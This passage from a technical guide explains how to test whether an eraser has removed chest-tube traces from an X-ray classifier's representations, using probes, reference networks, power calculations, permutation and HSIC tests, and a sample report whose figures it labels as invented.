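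If the probes' group of patients is too small, they will miss remaining traces of the artifact. In each round of the CANDID-PTX experiment, the eraser got roughly 11,000 X-rays and the probes only about 2,800. The researchers set minimum counts, such as 20 test images with a tube and 20 without for each diagnosis. These minimums make the AUC computable but not precise. With 20 images of tubes, the standard error of an AUC at chance is at least 0.065, however many images without tubes there are. Rotating the groups, so that each fifth of the patients serves once as the test group, makes better use of a small archive.

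There is one exception to the separation. A hospital that releases a fixed set of representations, and will never use the same eraser on another patient, can fit the eraser on the released set, including the test images. The probes must still be trained on patients outside the test set.

### Attacks that work

The probes should range from linear through low-rank quadratic to large MLPs, and should include a kernel classifier. The 2026 erasure papers add two attacks that take little compute: reducing the layer's dimension before probing, and undoing the eraser if it is invertible. If accuracy is still rising at the largest probe, the engineer should train a larger one.

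Each attack should get as much tuning as the classifier that reads the diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* tried several settings for the diagnosis probes but gave the tube attacks one fixed configuration, tuning only when to stop training and which of the two attacks to use. That can make the eraser look slightly better at both removing the tube signal and preserving the diagnosis.

Running the attacks on the original layer exposes broken code, bad labels and failed training. If a probe can't detect the tube before erasure, its failure afterwards is not evidence that the tube was removed. But a probe that passes this check may still miss what survives erasure, because the original layer probably stores the tube linearly and any remaining trace may be nonlinear.

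A harder check is to plant a trace in a copy of the erased layer. The engineer adds two units with values of 1 or −1, whose signs agree for 60% of the images with a tube and 40% of the images without one. The best possible probe on those two units is right 60% of the time, but no linear probe can use them. An attack that scores 50% on this copy would also have missed a real trace of the same kind.

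Selectivity and codelength can go in the report as descriptions of how easily a probe learned the tube, but neither replaces the leakage.

### Networks that never needed the tube

A probe may detect tubes from a network's representation even if tubes didn't predict the diagnosis in the training data, because a network that recognises ribs and lung edges can probably represent a plastic line too. To measure this, the engineer trains reference networks on data of that kind.

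Research on unlearning, the removal of chosen training examples' influence from a trained network, has used such references for the same reason. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and applied seven unlearning methods to make it forget the airplane class. They also trained networks from scratch without the airplanes. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on all ten classes, including airplanes. Five of the seven methods appear below.

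| Network | Airplanes recognised by the network itself (%) | Airplanes recognised by a linear probe (%) | Other classes recognised by the probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0.0 | 45.1 | 98.3 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | 98.1 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 54.2 | 23.9 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | 97.4 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | 98.1 |

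Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so even the network that never trained on these airplanes would fail a test that required chance accuracy. Features it learned for ships and birds probably help identify airplanes. Some useful features may also come from pretraining, since all the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection. Compared with the retrained network's 45.1%, SCRUB looks about as good as retraining, while POUR-P leaves the airplanes much easier for the probe to identify.

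One reference network isn't enough, because networks trained in the same way still differ. Yong and colleagues give only one retraining figure for the probe, so readers can't tell whether 54.2% is unusual. They handled variation better when they measured the overall similarity of the networks' layers with CKA, a score that is 1 for layers with the same geometry. The 45 pairs among ten retrained networks gave an interval from 0.777 to 0.836 for the airplane images. An eleventh retrained network, held out as a control, fell inside the interval in nearly all of 10,000 resamplings of the ten. All seven unlearned networks fell outside it every time, including SCRUB at 0.517, so a probe score close to the reference doesn't mean that the two layers are alike. The control result was inconclusive on one of the six measures, where the network fell outside the interval in 18% of resamplings.

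The researchers also fine-tuned the networks on five airplane images to measure how quickly they relearned the class. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90% accuracy on airplanes, after 44 to 48 passes through the images. SSD needed only 25 to 35 passes, so it had kept something that retraining would have lost. Amnesiac had a probe score similar to SSD's but did not reach 90% in any of three runs, so a probe score is a poor predictor of how fast a network will relearn.

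Training ten reference networks took just under one GPU-hour in this small setting, but retraining a large model can take too much compute to be practical. If the hospital only fine-tuned someone else's network, it can repeat just the fine-tuning on clean data. Both versions then keep whatever the network learned from the original developer's training.

For chest tubes, the engineer can get clean data by discarding images. In CANDID-PTX, 1.1% of the X-rays without pneumothorax show a tube. Dropping 1,232 of the 1,253 X-rays that show both pneumothorax and a tube lowers the rate among X-rays with pneumothorax to the same level and leaves 18,005 of the 19,237 images. The engineer would train several networks on the remaining images, with different random seeds, and report the range of probe scores.

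If the probes score equally well on the erased layer and the reference networks, the eraser has made tubes about as hard to find as they would be in a network without the shortcut. That may be all the engineer wanted. As with untrained networks, though, the engineer can claim the tube is gone only if the probes score near the baseline.

### What 2,000 images can reveal

If a probe guesses at random on *n* test images, half of them with a tube, its accuracy varies around 50% with a standard error of

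$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}.$$

With 2,000 images, the standard error of a probe's accuracy at chance (50%) is 1.1 percentage points. A probe's score is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is above 51.8%, which is 1.64 standard errors over chance. A probe whose true accuracy is 51% scores that high less than a quarter of the time, and one at 52% does so a little more than half the time. The test will therefore usually miss a leak of less than about 2 points. A leak must be about 2.8 points for the test to have an 80% chance of catching it.

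The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so detecting a leak of 1 point with the same 80% chance takes about 15,500 images. A test on 300 images with drains (as many as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' students found by hand) and 300 without has that chance only if the leak is at least about 5 points.

These figures assume one image per patient. If the 2,000 images come from 500 patients with four each, and the probe's errors on a patient's images have a correlation of 0.5, the images are worth 800 independent ones and the standard error is 1.8 points. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* accounts for this by resampling whole patients 1,000 times and recomputing every score. The paper notes that its intervals cover variation from the test data but not from training, so the engineer should also retrain the probes with several seeds.

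### The best of ten attacks

Trying several attacks raises the expected highest score even when no trace of the artifact remains. If ten independent attacks guess at random on 2,000 images, the best of them scores 51.7% on average, which is 1.54 standard errors above chance. There is a 40% chance that at least one passes 51.8%, the 5% significance threshold for a single attack. To keep the false-positive rate at 5% for the best of ten, the threshold has to rise to 52.9%.

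Correcting for multiple tests can change whether a result is significant. On CelebA, TC-LEACE's advantage for linear probes had p-values between 0.014 and 0.039. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) After the researchers corrected for the twelve tests in their plan, the p-values rose to between 0.056 and 0.109, and the advantage was no longer significant.

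Choosing the best attack on a validation set and scoring only that one on the test images removes the selection bias. But the attack chosen on a small validation set may be weak, as happened with DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, so the report should still list every score.

Using probe scores to decide when erasure is finished creates the opposite bias. Obliviator's rounds continue until probe accuracy is close to the majority baseline. If the engineer uses scores from the test images for this, they will tend to stop at a round where the probes scored low by chance, and will report too little leakage. The engineer should use other images to decide when to stop.

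To claim removal, the engineer has to show that leakage is below the tolerance. This means adding 1.64 standard errors to each probe's score and checking that the upper limit is within the tolerance. A score that isn't significantly above chance is not enough, since a tiny test set would give that result for almost any eraser. Running several attacks requires no further correction, because every one has to pass. It does make passing harder, though, since one of them may score high by luck. With ten independent attacks and 2,000 images, the highest upper limit for a perfect eraser would typically be about 3.6 points above chance. Lowering it to 2 points takes about 6,300 images.

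### Shuffled labels

The calculations above treat the attacks as independent, which they aren't, since they train and score on the same images. A permutation test avoids that assumption. The engineer keeps each probe's predictions, shuffles the tube labels among the test images, scores all the probes against the shuffled labels and records the best score. After *B* shuffles, of which *b* gave a best score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

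$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

For a claim about patients with the same diagnosis, the engineer shuffles the tube labels only within each diagnosis. Otherwise the shuffling would also break the link between tubes and pneumothorax, and a probe that detects only the diagnosis would appear to detect the tube. If patients have several images, shuffling the labels image by image makes chance scores look less variable than they are. The simplest fix is to use one test image per patient.

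A more thorough version is to shuffle the labels in the probes' *training* data and retrain the probes. This takes longer, but it also accounts for random variation in training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* did this, shuffling within each diagnosis, and took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting AUCs as the level that chance can reach. That level was 0.523 on CelebA, from 400 shuffled runs, and 0.578 on the X-rays, from only 20. With so few runs, the percentile depends almost entirely on the one or two highest AUCs. The smallest possible p-value is also 0.048 with 20 shuffles, compared with 0.002 with 500.

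An engineer can also run a permutation test without a probe, by comparing HSIC, the measure of dependence that several erasers minimise, with its values when the labels are shuffled. The comparison is necessary because the usual estimate of HSIC is above zero even when the representation and the label are independent.

In the layer with four clusters, the test's result depends heavily on the number of images. With two images at each corner and the similarities used before (0.5 for neighbouring corners, 0.25 for opposite ones), the HSIC is 0.031. There are 70 ways to give four of the eight images a tube label, and their average HSIC is also 0.031. In 54 of the 70, the HSIC is at least as high as the real value, so the p-value is 0.77, even though the corners determine the label exactly. With 25 images at each corner, the real value is still 0.031, but shuffled labels average 0.002 and exceed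 0.006 only about once in 20 times, so the test easily rejects independence.

The HSIC test can detect patterns that none of the chosen probes can learn, so it is worth running alongside them, as Simai and his co-authors did. It can miss fine patterns if its kernel is too wide, so it is worth trying several widths and treating them like several attacks. It also doesn't measure the dependence in points of accuracy, so the report needs the probes as well.

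### A sample report

All the figures in this report are invented. The hospital group has enough X-rays to balance every set of images, with equal numbers for the four combinations of tube and diagnosis. This requires 4,750 X-rays with a tube and no pneumothorax, but CANDID-PTX has only 170. An engineer with a smaller archive would report the AUC separately for each diagnosis and accept a wider tolerance.

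| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Layer | Last hidden layer of a pneumothorax classifier, 512 units |
| Eraser | Autoencoder with an HSIC penalty computed within each diagnosis |
| Images for fitting the eraser | 8,000 |
| Images for training and tuning the probes | 8,000 and 1,000, from other patients |
| Test images | 2,000, from other patients again |
| Images per patient | One |
| Input to the probes | The layer and the true diagnosis |
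| Baseline | 50%, standard error 1.1 points |
| Tolerance, fixed in advance | 4 points |
| Reference | Five networks trained with tubes equally common in both diagnoses |
| Diagnosis of untreated patients, AUC | 0.89 before erasure, 0.87 after |

The probe scores are accuracies in percent. The upper limit is the score on the erased layer plus 1.64 standard errors.

| Attack | Original layer | Planted trace (best possible 60) | Erased layer | Upper limit | Reference networks |
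|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94.1 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 63–68 |
| Low-rank quadratic | 94.6 | 58.2 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 66–71 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 95.2 | 55.7 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 69–74 |
| MLP, five hidden layers | 95.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 52.9 | 68–74 |
| RBF kernel | 93.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.8 | 67–72 |
| MLP after reduction to 32 dimensions | 92.7 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 53.5 | 65–70 |

The best of the six attacks scored 52.0% on the erased layer. In 1,000 shuffles of the test labels within each diagnosis, the best of the six did at least that well 15% of the time, so the score could easily be luck. Every upper limit is below 54%, so the eraser meets the tolerance. Tubes are also harder to find in the erased layer than in any of the reference networks.

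Three of the six attacks missed the planted trace. The linear probe could not have detected it, but the kernel classifier and the MLP on the reduced layer could have, so their low scores on the erased layer are weak evidence that no trace of that kind remains. The HSIC test, with 500 shuffles, gave a p-value of 0.41 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.008 among those with it. Some dependence on the tube therefore remains in the second group, and the engineer can't claim that the layer is independent of tubes.

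This report supports the following claim: "We trained each of the six listed probes on 8,000 labelled X-rays and gave it the diagnosis. With 95% confidence, none of them detects chest tubes in the erased layer with more than 54% accuracy in new patients from this hospital group, averaged over equal numbers of patients with and without pneumothorax. The baseline is 50%."
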